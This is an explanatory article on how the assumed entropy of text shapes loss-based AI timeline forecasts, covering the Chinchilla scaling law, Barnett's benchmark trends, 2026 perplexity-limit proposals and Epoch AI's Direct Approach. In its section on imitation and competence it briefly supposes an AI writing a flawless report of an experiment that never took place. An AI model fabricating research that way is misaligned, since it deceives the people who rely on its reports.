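# How the assumed entropy of text changes AI timeline forecasts based on a loss target

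## Prediction loss, the entropy of text and scaling laws

In pretraining, the first stage of its training, a large language model learns from an enormous body of human writing to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). The loss measures how badly it predicts. Loss falls in a regular way as developers use more computation for training, and some forecasters use this regularity to estimate when transformative AI will arrive, meaning AI whose effect on society is comparable to the industrial revolution's. They pick a loss low enough that a model reaching it would plausibly be transformative, work out how much computation that would take, and estimate when anyone will have that much. The best-known forecast of this kind is the Direct Approach, which the research organisation Epoch AI published in 2023.

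Loss cannot fall to zero, because human writing is partly unpredictable, even to a perfect predictor. A forecast built on a loss target therefore depends on an assumption about how much of the loss is randomness in the text and how much is error that a better model could remove, and there is no established figure for this split. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that AI developers compare their models by loss and agree on limits to it. He names four difficulties with the idea. One is an "unknown floor", according to Larsen, Lifland and Westover's *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026).

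### Surprise, loss and text entropy

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The surprisal of the token that actually comes next is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, measured in nats, and cross-entropy loss is the average surprisal over a long stretch of real text. Suppose the text "She put the kettle" continues "on and read the", with one token per word, and the model gives those four words probabilities of 0.90, 0.25, 0.02 and 0.50. Their surprisals are 0.11, 1.39, 3.91 and 0.69 nats, which average 1.52. The word "read" accounts for nearly two thirds of the total.

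Loss can also be expressed in bits or as perplexity. With base-2 logarithms the unit is the bit, and 1 nat is about 1.44 bits. Greene (2026) explains in *Compression and Intelligence* that a token's surprise in bits is the smallest number of bits in which anyone who has the model can store that token exactly, so a better predictor is also a better compressor. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss in nats, so "log-perplexity" is another word for loss. A loss of 1.52 is a perplexity of about 4.6, the same average surprise as a random pick among 4.6 equally likely tokens. All of these measures describe the pretrained model. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards, though researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model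 will be when pretraining ends.

Suppose that at some point in a text, writers continue with one word 70 percent of the time and with another word 30 percent of the time. A perfect predictor assigns exactly these probabilities but still cannot determine which word comes next. Its average surprise is −0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3, or 0.611 nats, the lowest any predictor can achieve. The text entropy, H, is the average of this minimum over a whole source of text. A cruder model that gives each word a probability of one half has an average surprise of ln 2, or 0.693 nats. The extra 0.082 nats comes from the error in the model's probabilities.

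Statisticians call that price the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. If p stands for the true probabilities and q for the model's, it is the average of ln(p/q) over text drawn from p. The split into entropy and error always works, because ln(1/q) = ln(1/p) + ln(p/q) for every token, and averaging both sides gives

loss = H + KL divergence.

The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the model's probabilities match the true ones. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, the technical paper behind the Direct Approach, start from this identity because the KL divergence also determines how easily a judge could tell the model's text from a person's. To apply it per token, they assume that language is stationary and ergodic, which roughly means that its statistics do not drift as the text goes on and that one long enough sample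 is representative of the whole. They concede that real languages are neither, but treat the assumption as a useful approximation.

Anyone with access to a model can measure its loss by running it on text it has not seen, but H depends on the true probabilities, which nobody knows. Every measured loss is an upper bound on H, and each better model lowers the bound, but there is no general test for whether the bound has reached H. Liu (2024), in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, gives the example of a long string of digits that looks random, with an apparent entropy of ln 10 (about 2.3 nats) per digit, but comes from the decimal expansion of π multiplied by a power of ten. The entropy is zero for a reader who recognizes this.

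H also depends on the source of text, so "the entropy of English" is a loose phrase. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) tested one model on many collections of text. Its loss was 0.34 bits per byte on GitHub code, 0.48 on legal documents, 0.67 on general web pages and 1.03 on chat logs. (In plain English text, a byte is one character.) Because these are losses rather than entropies, part of the spread may come from the model's uneven skill. But the losses differ by a factor of three, so a single H is very unlikely to fit all these collections.

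### The Chinchilla law

To get from a loss to an amount of computation, a forecaster needs a scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts loss from the size of the training run. Most loss-based forecasts take theirs from the Hoffmann paper. Its authors, at DeepMind, trained more than 400 language models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They then fitted this formula to the final losses:

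L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. A/N^α is the loss that remains because a model of limited size cannot represent the ideal predictor, even with perfect training. B/D^β is the loss that remains because training stops after a finite number of steps on a finite sample of text. A and B set the size of the two terms, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. It is called the irreducible loss, or the fitted floor, and everything above it is reducible loss.

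Hoffmann and colleagues write that E "should correspond to the entropy of natural text". This is still the textbook interpretation, and a recent survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), repeats it. If it is right, E = H, and the reducible loss is exactly the KL divergence between human text and the model. But E is a constant chosen to fit a curve to some training runs, and there are reasons to doubt that it equals H, which is a property of the text itself. None of the runs got close to E (the colour scale on the chart that displays them stops at a loss of 2.0), so its value is inferred from the way the losses flatten out as the runs get bigger.

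The Chinchilla paper prints rounded constants. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found more precise values in comments that the DeepMind team had left in the paper's source file: E = 1.6934, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.3392 and β = 0.2849. The paper rounds β to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13 percent when D is around 10^11. The unrounded constants are therefore better for calculations, although Besiroglu and colleagues also refitted the law to data they reconstructed from the paper's chart and got a different set, with a floor of 1.82.

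The model that gave the law its nickname makes a convenient test case. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters, and DeepMind trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens. With the unrounded constants the parameter term comes to 0.085 nats and the data term to 0.142, so

L = 1.693 + 0.085 + 0.142 = 1.921 nats (after rounding).

Irreducible loss makes up nearly nine tenths of Chinchilla's predicted loss. Under the scaling law, even a much larger model trained for much longer could lower the loss by no more than the remaining 0.227 nats.

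*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) calls the formula "the quintessential loss model for LLMs" and finds that it describes the original runs well. But when the study fitted the formula to smaller runs and used it to predict larger ones, the errors grew with the gap in compute. This matters for forecasts of transformative AI, which extrapolate across a very wide gap.

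### The lowest loss for a given amount of compute

Researchers measure training compute in FLOP, the total number of floating-point operations, and a simple approximation ties it to N and D:

C = 6ND

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Running a token through the model takes about 2 operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition, and the backward pass that works out the adjustments takes about 4. Hoffmann and colleagues compared the approximation with a detailed count for six model sizes and found that the two agreed to within 10 percent.

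A developer with a fixed C can spend it on a bigger model or on more data. A forecaster wants the best case, the split that gives the lowest loss. Substituting D = C/(6N) into the law leaves a reducible loss that depends on N alone:

R(N) = A/N^α + B·(6N/C)^β

The parameter term falls as N rises and the data term grows, so there is a minimum where the derivative is zero. Setting it to zero and multiplying through by N gives a tidy condition:

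αA/N^α = βB/D^β

At the best split, then, the two terms stand in a fixed ratio whatever the budget. Combining this condition with ND = C/6 yields the best model size and the best amount of data:

N_opt = G·(C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D_opt = (1/G)·(C/6)^(α/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) sets out the same derivation in full. What matters for forecasting is the next step, which is to put the two optima back into the law. Raising N_opt to the power −α gives C/6 the exponent −αβ/(α+β). Raising D_opt to the power −β gives it exactly the same exponent. The two terms merge into one:

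lowest reducible loss = K·C^(−γ), with γ = αβ/(α+β) and K = 6^γ·(A·G^(−α) + B·G^β)

With the unrounded constants, G is 1.30, γ is 0.1548 and K is about 1,075, so the lowest loss achievable with compute C is about 1.693 + 1075·C^(−0.155). Liu used the rounded constants and got 1070·C^(−0.154) for the reducible part. The exponents differ only in the third decimal place, but this changes the compute needed to bring the reducible loss down to 0.1 nats by about a third, from 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP with Liu's formula to 1.1 × 10^26 with the unrounded constants.

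| Training compute (FLOP) | Lowest reducible loss (nats per token) | Predicted loss (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 0.421 | 2.115 |
| 10^24 | 0.207 | 1.900 |
| 10^26 | 0.101 | 1.795 |
| 10^28 | 0.050 | 1.743 |
| 10^30 | 0.024 | 1.718 |

Each row uses 100 times the compute of the row above, which cuts the reducible loss by slightly more than half. Halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/γ) times the compute, or about 88 times, and cutting it tenfold takes nearly 3 million times. The total loss falls by a much smaller proportion. Going from 10^28 to 10^30 FLOP lowers the predicted total loss by 0.025 nats, or 1.5 percent.

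Halving the reducible loss takes so much compute because the exponents are small. Hoffmann and colleagues note that theory gives exponents of about one half for simpler networks and for the best possible training procedures. If α and β were both one half, γ would be one quarter, and halving the reducible loss would take only 16 times the compute. Hoffmann and colleagues suggest that future architectures and training methods should aim to raise the exponents, so the 90-fold figure applies to one family of models trained in one way around 2021.

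The assumption that developers find the best split between parameters and tokens matters much less. For Chinchilla's compute budget, the formula's optimum is about 41 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion tokens. DeepMind used 70 billion and 1.4 trillion, but the predicted loss differs by only 0.003 nats.

### Nats per token and bits per character

Scaling laws give loss in nats per token. Most estimates of the entropy of English, including those from before language models existed, come in bits per character. Converting takes the 1.44 bits in a nat and the average number of characters in a token. Liu measured the latter by running the tokenizer of GPT-2, the program that cuts text into tokens for that model, over a collection of Wikipedia articles, and found about 4.5 characters per token. On that figure:

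- 1 nat per token is about 0.32 bits per character
- 0.1 bits per character is about 0.31 nats per token

The Chinchilla floor of 1.69 nats per token equals 0.54 bits per character. An error of only 0.1 bits per character in the measured entropy of English equals 0.31 nats per token, which is more than Chinchilla's entire reducible loss.

The figure of 4.5 characters per token comes from a different tokenizer than the one the DeepMind team used, and the team's training text was mostly web pages and books, with only about 1 percent from Wikipedia. 0.1 bits per character would be 0.28 nats per token at 4 characters per token and 0.35 at 5. Liu comments that "a lot hinges on the exact tokenizer-dataset fit".

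The same problem affects comparisons between current models. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, observes that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. The total loss on a sentence is then spread over more tokens, so the loss per token is lower even if the model predicts the text no better. One company's losses may also not be comparable over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a concern that OpenAI's published losses do not correct for the new tokenizer introduced with GPT-4o.

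In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the published losses and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. OpenAI measured these losses on held-out code from its own codebase, so they do not belong on the Chinchilla curve. Still, they give a rough sense of scale. For more than three years, a leading laboratory reduced its pretraining loss by only about two hundredths a year, and people's estimates of the floor also differ by hundredths.

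### From a loss target to a date

A forecast based on loss starts with a target, T. Some forecasters choose T as a level of total loss. Others choose the gap that should remain between the model and human text. Epoch AI does this by asking how many tokens a judge would have to read to tell the two apart. Either way, T must be above E because, as Barnett and Besiroglu note, a model would need infinite computation to reach E under the scaling law.

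Turning the compute-optimal formula around then gives the compute that the target requires:

C = (K/(T − E))^(1/γ) ≈ (1075/(T − E))^6.46

A target 0.1 nats above the floor requires 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, and one 0.05 nats above it requires 9.5 × 10^27. The formula depends on the target T and the floor E only through their difference. Both are around 1.7 or 1.8 nats, but their difference may be a few hundredths of a nat, and the formula raises it to a power of about −6.5.

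The rest of the forecast projects the supply of compute. The compute available for the largest training run in a given year is the money someone will spend on it multiplied by the FLOP that a dollar buys. Better algorithms let the same FLOP reach a lower loss, so forecasters multiply physical compute by the algorithmic gain since some base year to get effective compute. Barnett and Besiroglu put a probability distribution on the compute requirement and combine it with estimates of algorithmic progress, hardware progress and the share of world output people will be willing to spend. The forecast date is the year the supply of effective compute first meets the requirement. Since supply grows by a multiple each year, the delay depends on the requirement's order of magnitude. A target that halves the gap multiplies the requirement by 88, which delays the forecast date by about two years if effective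 compute grows tenfold a year and about four if it grows threefold.

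## Forecasts that aim at an absolute loss level

The simplest forecast of this kind estimates when models will reach a given total loss, such as 0.6 bits per character or a perplexity of 12. Anyone can compare a measured loss with this target without knowing the entropy of the text. But the forecaster needs a reason to choose that target, and the usual reason has been that it is close to the text's entropy.

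### Trend lines through benchmark records

Matthew Barnett, who later co-wrote the technical paper behind the Direct Approach, posted a forecast like this in 2021 in the journal of the forecasting site Metaculus. His target was 0.6 bits per character, the lower end of a range estimated by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. Around 1950 Shannon had people guess English text one character at a time and recorded how many guesses each character took. From the counts he estimated that the entropy of English is between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character for a reader who has seen the previous 100 characters. He warned that the lower figure strictly holds only for an ideal predictor, while his counts came from people.

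Barnett took the data for his trends from Papers With Code, a website that collected benchmark results from researchers. Eight of its language-modelling benchmarks had at least five record-setting papers, including one from 2020 or later. For each, he fitted a straight line to the record losses over time and solved for the date when the line reaches 0.6 bits per character. He did this in two ways. The first used one data point for each new record, and the second used one point every 14 days, set at the record on that day. The second therefore gives more weight to long stretches without progress.

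| Benchmark | One point per record | One point every 14 days |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103 | November 2021 | September 2022 |
| Text8 | March 2022 | March 2025 |
| WikiText-2 | June 2022 | October 2024 |
| enwik8 | June 2022 | February 2023 |
| Hutter Prize | June 2022 | March 2025 |
| Penn Treebank (words) | July 2024 | September 2024 |
| One Billion Word | January 2029 | April 2027 |
| Penn Treebank (characters) | November 2034 | April 2035 |

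The first method gives a median date of June 2022 and a mean of December 2024. The mean is much later because three benchmarks lie far from the other five, which fall within eight months of each other. The second method gives a median of December 2024 and a mean of January 2026. Barnett concluded that either the trends would soon break down or human-level language models would probably arrive within a decade or two, most likely in the mid-2020s.

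The spread of dates is weak evidence about the entropy of English. The two Penn Treebank benchmarks use the same newspaper articles, one split into words and the other into characters, yet their dates are ten years apart. The Hutter Prize and enwik8 benchmarks both consist of the first 100 million bytes of a Wikipedia download, and the second method puts them two years apart. Such differences come from which papers people happened to submit and how hard researchers were working on each benchmark. Barnett acknowledged that the submissions were incomplete, that many recent records relied on extra training data, and that he had used one entropy figure for all the benchmarks instead of estimating the entropy of each one's text.

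He tested other thresholds near Shannon's estimate and reported that they changed the result "by a few years at most" for any benchmark. On this evidence, a forecaster could be wrong about the entropy of text by a good margin and still get roughly the right decade.

### What "human-level" loss could mean

Barnett called his target human-level, but he defined it as the entropy of text. He acknowledged that a model at that level would, strictly speaking, be superhuman. People have a much higher loss when they predict text. They can write well without being able to say how likely each of 50,000 possible tokens is to come next.

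Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction*, compared people with models in two experiments. One measured how often the first guess was right and the other measured perplexity. In both, people did consistently worse than even relatively small models such as Ada, the smallest version of GPT-3 that OpenAI sold. If a forecast had used human prediction loss as its target for transformative AI, models would therefore have met the target by about 2020, when AI was not transformative.

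Confusing the two quantities would also put the floor far too high. Shannon's range is 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character. At 4.5 characters per token, that range is 2.2 nats per token wide, which is more than Chinchilla's whole predicted loss of 1.92.

A third candidate depends on how well a model writes. In *Estimation of Gap Between Current Language Models and Human Performance*, Shen, Oualil and colleagues (2017) had people rate sentences generated by language models. The ratings were closely correlated with perplexity, rising as it fell, so the researchers could extrapolate to the perplexity at which a model's sentences would pass as human, about 12 per word. They concluded that language models needed another 10 to 20 years of research, which would mean between 2027 and 2037.

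Barnett cited the perplexity of 12 in support of his own target, and the two roughly agree. At the average word length he gave for the Penn Treebank, 5.6 characters, a perplexity of 12 is 0.64 bits per character, and Shannon's 0.6 is a perplexity of 10.3. But how close a model with a perplexity of 12 is to human text depends on the true entropy. If the entropy is 0.6 bits per character, the remaining gap is 0.16 nats per word. If it is 0.5, the gap is 0.54 nats, more than three times as large. The ratings show that people accept the sentences, but a forecaster can't tell from them how large the gap is.

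### Straight lines and power laws

Barnett's forecast was insensitive to the threshold because he used straight lines. If the loss starts at L₀ and falls by s every year, it reaches a target T after

t = (L₀ − T)/s

years. Lowering the target by δ delays the date by δ/s, wherever the target lies. The OpenAI losses that Cotra and Denain analysed give an idea of the size. At the slope they found for 2022 to early 2026, 0.022 nats a year, a target 0.05 nats lower takes another 2.3 years to reach. At the later slope of 0.156 it takes another four months. An error in the target costs a limited amount of time, and the amount depends only on the slope.

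However, a straight line extended far enough falls below the entropy of text and then below zero, which no loss can do. A scaling law such as Chinchilla's levels off instead, and the difference between the two is large near the target loss.

Suppose training compute starts at 10^22 FLOP and grows tenfold a year. Under the Chinchilla law, the reducible loss is 0.421 nats at the start and 0.207 two years later. A forecaster who extends a straight line through these two points would expect the loss to fall by 0.107 nats a year and reach the floor a little less than four years after the start. By then compute is close to 10^26 FLOP, but under the law the loss is still 0.10 nats above the floor. The remaining gap halves roughly every two years, so the loss never reaches the floor. The straight line and the curve give similar losses for the first two years, so a good fit to past records cannot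 show which is more accurate near the target.

If the fitted floor is the entropy of text, a forecast whose target is that entropy has a serious problem, because reaching the target would take infinite compute. Barnett acknowledged this in 2023, when he introduced the Direct Approach. His earlier method had defined human-level performance as reaching the entropy, and he had come to think that it passed over important details too easily. He instead set the target a small distance above the floor, and the Direct Approach is a way of working out that distance.

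If compute grows steadily, a power law predicts that loss falls more and more slowly, but OpenAI's losses began to fall about seven times faster in early 2026. Faster growth in compute or better algorithms could explain this speed-up without any change in the law. Part of it may also be an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but reports that the philosopher Toby Ord is concerned about it and that OpenAI admits the test set is small. Either way, a straight line fitted to the years before 2026 would have been badly wrong about 2026 because of its slope, not because of the choice of target.

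### Where two fitted trends cross

Scaling laws have also produced an absolute loss level. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) fitted the first widely used laws of this kind, two years before Chinchilla. Their formulas have no constant like E, so loss is a pure power of compute. The exponent is about 0.05, which means each tenfold increase in compute lowers the total loss by 11 percent, indefinitely. They note that the trend must eventually flatten because language has some entropy, and they try to find the point by which this must happen.

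"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" finds an absolute loss level by comparing two of its own trends. The first is the lowest loss a developer can reach with a given amount of compute. The second is the lowest loss that a given amount of data allows, however big the model. In these fits, the data used by the most efficient training runs grows only as about C^0.26, where C is compute. The limit set by data therefore falls with compute at an exponent of about 0.025, half that of the first trend. The compute trend starts higher but falls faster, so it eventually drops below the data limit, and the two formulas contradict each other.

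Kaplan and colleagues put the crossing at around 10^4 petaflop/s-days of compute, with about 10^12 parameters, 10^12 tokens and a loss of 1.7 nats per token. A petaflop/s-day is 8.64 × 10^19 operations, so the compute is about 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP, only about 1.5 times what Chinchilla used. They say the simplest interpretation is that the laws break down at or before this point. They also conjecture that a model at the crossing may have extracted all the reliable information in the text, in which case 1.7 nats per token is a rough estimate of the entropy of language.

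That is very close to Chinchilla's fitted floor of 1.69, but the match is not good evidence for either figure. The studies used different text and different tokenizers. The crossing is also poorly determined because the two trends are nearly parallel, so a 1 percent error in one of them changes the compute at which they cross by about half. Kaplan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in that compute in either direction, which corresponds to a loss between 1.5 and 1.9 nats along their compute trend.

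There is also less reason now to expect the compute trend to cross the data limit. The Chinchilla study by Hoffmann and colleagues found that data and model size should both grow roughly as the square root of compute. At that rate the data limit falls almost as fast as the compute trend, and the two meet only at amounts of compute that nobody will ever have. Developers passed 10^24 FLOP in 2022, and loss has kept falling.

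A floor in a scaling law can greatly raise the compute needed to reach an absolute loss target. On the 2020 compute trend, a loss of 1.70 takes about 10^24 FLOP. On the Chinchilla law, the same loss is less than 0.01 nats above the floor and takes about 5 × 10^33 FLOP. The laws were fitted to different texts, so these are not two estimates for the same task. But most of the gap of nearly ten orders of magnitude comes from the shape of the curves, since the Chinchilla curve flattens near its floor while the 2020 trend keeps falling steadily.

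### Perplexity limits in 2026

Absolute loss levels came back into discussion in November 2026, this time as limits. Pachocki's proposed limits would hold until developers can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed the proposal, and that on 30 November he and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called on AI companies to agree on limits to how smart superintelligence gets, with safeguards before each step up. In a passage of his article that Davidmanheim quotes, Pachocki also expects "further transformative capabilities" once log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. These figures, like OpenAI's other published losses, are for the company's own code.

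Pachocki concedes that nobody knows the entropy of the test data, which is the floor for the loss, according to a report by 杨 (2026) for the Chinese technology site DoNews, *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线*. He adds that near the floor, a tiny drop in perplexity can bring a huge gain in intelligence. His markers so far, from the same report, are about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, which could hold a fluent conversation, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for models that solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the recent slope. That step would close more than half of the remaining gap to the floor if the entropy of the code is 0.65, but only a sixth if it is 0.40.

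Larsen and colleagues are not very worried about the unknown floor. They think it makes it difficult to decide when a limit should start to apply, but that development should slow down now in any case. That is a reasonable answer for a limit, which can be set at today's loss. It doesn't help forecasters, who have to predict what will happen at a loss nobody has reached.

Kaplan, the 2020 paper's first author, replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own loss curve. He calls loss an excellent research tool but objects to basing a limit on it, for reasons that don't involve the entropy floor. He argues that loss misses much of what makes models capable, that it is easy to game, and that limiting it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

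The first of them also applies to forecasts, because a loss target only works if a given loss corresponds to a given level of ability. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tested this on open-weight reasoning models. Among models with the same base-model perplexity, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rose about half as fast as they did at the frontier of such models (52 percent, with a confidence interval of 35 to 75). The result was the same whether the perplexity came from code, web text or mixed data. Ivanov is unsure whether it carries over to the leading companies' closed models, but OpenAI's history suggests that something similar happened there. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same pretraining loss, despite being released almost three years apart, and that the company's progress from 2023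 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models.

So even a forecaster who knew the entropy exactly and correctly predicted when models would reach a given loss could be years off about when they would gain a particular ability. Mowshowitz also quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying of OpenAI's chart that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

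## Epoch AI's Direct Approach: a target just above the floor

To decide how far above the entropy of text the target should lie, Barnett and Besiroglu choose a length of text over which a judge should not be able to tell the model from a person. They convert that length into a gap in nats per token and use the Chinchilla law to find the compute that gets there. The argument has four premises:

- If nobody can tell a model's work from a human expert's, the model is at least as competent as the expert.
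- The KL divergence between human text and the model determines how fast an ideal judge can tell them apart.
- Human judges need more text than an ideal judge, by a constant factor.
- The reducible loss in the scaling law is that KL divergence.

The last premise again assumes that E = H. The other three concern judges and competence, and they determine how small the gap has to be.

### From imitation to competence

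The first premise comes from Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine passes if a questioner can't tell it from a person. The reasoning is that any weakness in a model's competence would show up somewhere in its output, and a good enough judge could use it to identify the model. Barnett and Besiroglu give the example of a model that writes long, original code bases similar in all relevant respects to those on GitHub, including whether they compile. Such a model must have learned to program, at least in a functional sense.

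Since no model can imitate people perfectly, Epoch defines a graded measure called k-performance, which is the average number of tokens (or moves, or other samples) that a judge must see to tell the model reliably from a human expert. The judge can use tools and take unlimited time. A chess program with a k-performance of 250 moves against a grandmaster judge would be very hard to identify as a program in a single game, because most games end well before move 250. It therefore probably plays about as well as a grandmaster.

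The task for transformative AI is science. In an interactive version of the model, Epoch AI treats producing scientific work that nobody can distinguish from the real thing as a strong candidate for a transformative ability. Barnett defends using papers as a stand-in for research by arguing that a process which reliably produces good, honest papers must somehow carry out the research. This relies heavily on the judge to recognise honest papers, but an AI could write a flawless report of an experiment that never took place, and a judge who read only the report could not tell.

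### How long an ideal judge needs

Suppose a text is equally likely to come from a person or a model, and a judge knows the exact probability that each would write any given token. After every token, the judge multiplies the odds by the ratio of the two probabilities. If the first token is twice as likely from a person, the odds become 2 to 1 in favour of a person. If the second is 1.5 times as likely from the model, they fall to 1.33 to 1. A third token that is four times as likely from a person and a fourth that is twice as likely raise them to 10.7 to 1. If the judge planned to stop at 10 to 1, they now answer "person". This is a sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald analysed in 1945. No other method reaches the same reliability with fewer tokens on average.

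Taking logarithms turns the multiplications into additions. If p is the human probability of a token and q the model's, the token adds ln(p/q) to a running total. When a person is writing, the average of ln(p/q) is by definition the KL divergence per token, which is the gap. The total therefore wanders up and down but drifts towards "person" by one gap per token. Wald showed that the average total at the stopping point equals the average number of tokens read times the drift. If the judge stops at odds of 10 to 1, the total at that point is about ln 10, or 2.30 nats, so

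tokens an ideal judge needs ≈ ln(10)/gap

Chinchilla's predicted gap is 0.227 nats, so an ideal judge would identify it after about 10 tokens.

The constant ln 10, or 2.30, is Liu's rule of thumb. Barnett and Besiroglu have the judge stop at 90 percent confidence, which means odds of 9 to 1, and their formula also counts the one time in ten that the total drifts to the wrong answer. Their constant is therefore (0.9 − 0.1) × ln 9, or 1.76. With this lower constant, a model has to get about a quarter closer to human text to last for the same number of tokens, which takes almost six times the compute. The definition of k-performance uses the word "reliably" without setting a confidence level. A judge who requires 99 percent confidence reads for longer before deciding, so the constant rises to 4.50 and the compute requirement is about 400 times lower than at 90 percent.

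The gap comes from the model's loss on human text, so it gives the drift only when a person is writing. When the model is writing, the drift is the average of ln(q/p) over the model's own text, which is generally a different number. Liu assumes the two are about equal once the model is close enough to human.

### How much slower people are

Nobody knows the exact probability that a particular scientist will follow "the" with "enzyme". To describe a human judge, Barnett and Besiroglu divide each update by a slowdown factor, s. If a token should move the log-odds by 0.5 nats and s is 10, the judge moves by 0.05. The judge then needs s times as much text, which gives the central formula of the approach:

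k ≈ s·ln(10)/gap, or equivalently gap ≈ s·ln(10)/k

In Epoch AI's second description of the slowdown, the judge updates correctly but notices only a fraction of the evidence. Someone checking whether a picture is machine-made, for instance, may look for obvious artefacts and miss the statistical evidence in individual pixels. A judge who notices one token in ten gains evidence at the same average rate as one with a slowdown of 10.

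If people are slow to spot a model's text, that text can differ more from human text and still pass, so the model needs less compute and the forecast is more optimistic.

Barnett and Besiroglu propose an experiment to measure s. Volunteers would uncover a text one word at a time and stop when they were 90 percent sure whether a person or a model wrote it. They would earn rewards for speed and for accuracy close to 90 percent. Dividing the number of words they needed by the number an ideal judge would need gives s. Repeating the experiment with several models would show whether s is constant.

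Liu notes that to work out what an ideal judge would do with a particular text, experimenters need the probability that a person would write it, and they can't get that from a body of text for a phrase it doesn't contain. Liu suggests having volunteers tell apart two language models, or one model at two settings for how randomly it picks tokens, because experimenters can then calculate the probabilities exactly. This would also keep the entropy of text out of the measurement. With a human source, experimenters have to estimate the gap as loss minus an assumed floor, so any error in the floor carries over into s.

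### The central case

Epoch AI had no such measurements, so it polled its own staff. Its estimate of the slowdown has a median of 53.1, a 15th percentile of 9.84 and an 85th percentile of 290, and it calls the slowdown perhaps the most subjective of all the model's parameters. For k-performance, the 80 percent interval runs from 2,000 to 222,000 tokens. Both distributions are lognormal, meaning their logarithms follow a bell curve, so the median k-performance is the geometric mean of the interval's two ends, about 21,000 tokens.

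Epoch AI's staff started from the length of a typical scientific paper, which they estimate at 8.4 pages of 500 words, or 5,600 tokens at three quarters of a word per token. The median k is nearly four times that length. *Now this is forecasting*, a guide to the Direct Approach by the AI research group Convergence Analysis, notes that one could reasonably ask a language model to fool the judge over a larger body of literature than one paper. Barnett and Besiroglu suspect that the choice of k is the largest uncertainty in the approach. They suggest calibrating k on games such as chess and Go, where people already know how much compute it took to reach human level.

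The medians give a target gap of

53.1 × 2.30/21,000 ≈ 0.0058 nats per token

This gap is about one fortieth of Chinchilla's. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, reaching it takes about 10^34 FLOP. The compute-optimal model would have 2 × 10^15 parameters and train on 9 × 10^17 tokens, more than half a million times as many tokens as Chinchilla. Its predicted total loss is 1.699 nats, compared with a floor of 1.693.

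The staff's uncertainty about s and k makes the range for the compute requirement very wide. If the two vary independently, the 80 percent interval is 0.00025 to 0.14 nats for the target gap and roughly 10^25 to 10^43 FLOP for compute. The lower end is about the size of the largest training run in 2023. Barnett and Besiroglu criticise an earlier forecast by Ajeya Cotra, which estimates compute from comparisons with biology, for a range of more than 20 orders of magnitude. Their own inputs give a range of 18 orders of magnitude for the middle 80 percent alone. They argue that theirs has the advantage that experiments could narrow it by several orders of magnitude.

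### Liu's version and the chat game

Liu uses the same formula with different inputs. With a slowdown of 10, a model needs a gap of 10 × 2.30/1,000, or 0.023 nats, to last 1,000 tokens. That is four times Epoch AI's central gap. Liu's text is 21 times shorter, which allows a larger gap, but the judge is five times quicker, which offsets part of this.

Liu puts GPT-4's training compute at 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Such a judge would need about 170 tokens, or 150 words, to tell GPT-4's text from a human's. A 4,000-word scientific paper is 27 times as long. Going undetected for that length would take about 2 billion times as much compute, which Liu estimates would cost 200 years of world output at GPT-4's price per FLOP. Liu concludes that the first artificial general intelligence will almost certainly not be a scaled-up GPT.

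| Inputs | Slowdown s | k (tokens) | Target gap (nats per token) | Compute on the Chinchilla law (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu's short text | 10 | 1,000 | 0.023 | 1 × 10^30 |
| Liu's scientific paper | 10 | 4,800 | 0.0048 | 4 × 10^34 |
| Epoch AI's slowdown, one paper | 53.1 | 5,600 | 0.022 | 2 × 10^30 |
| Epoch AI's medians | 53.1 | 21,000 | 0.0058 | 1 × 10^34 |
| Liu's slowdown, Epoch AI's k | 10 | 21,000 | 0.0011 | 5 × 10^38 |

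Only the ratio of s to k matters, which is why Liu's paper and Epoch AI's medians give results within a factor of four of each other despite disagreeing about both inputs. A better estimate of s alone can therefore change the result greatly. Lowering s from 53.1 to 10 while keeping Epoch AI's k raises the requirement nearly 50,000 times.

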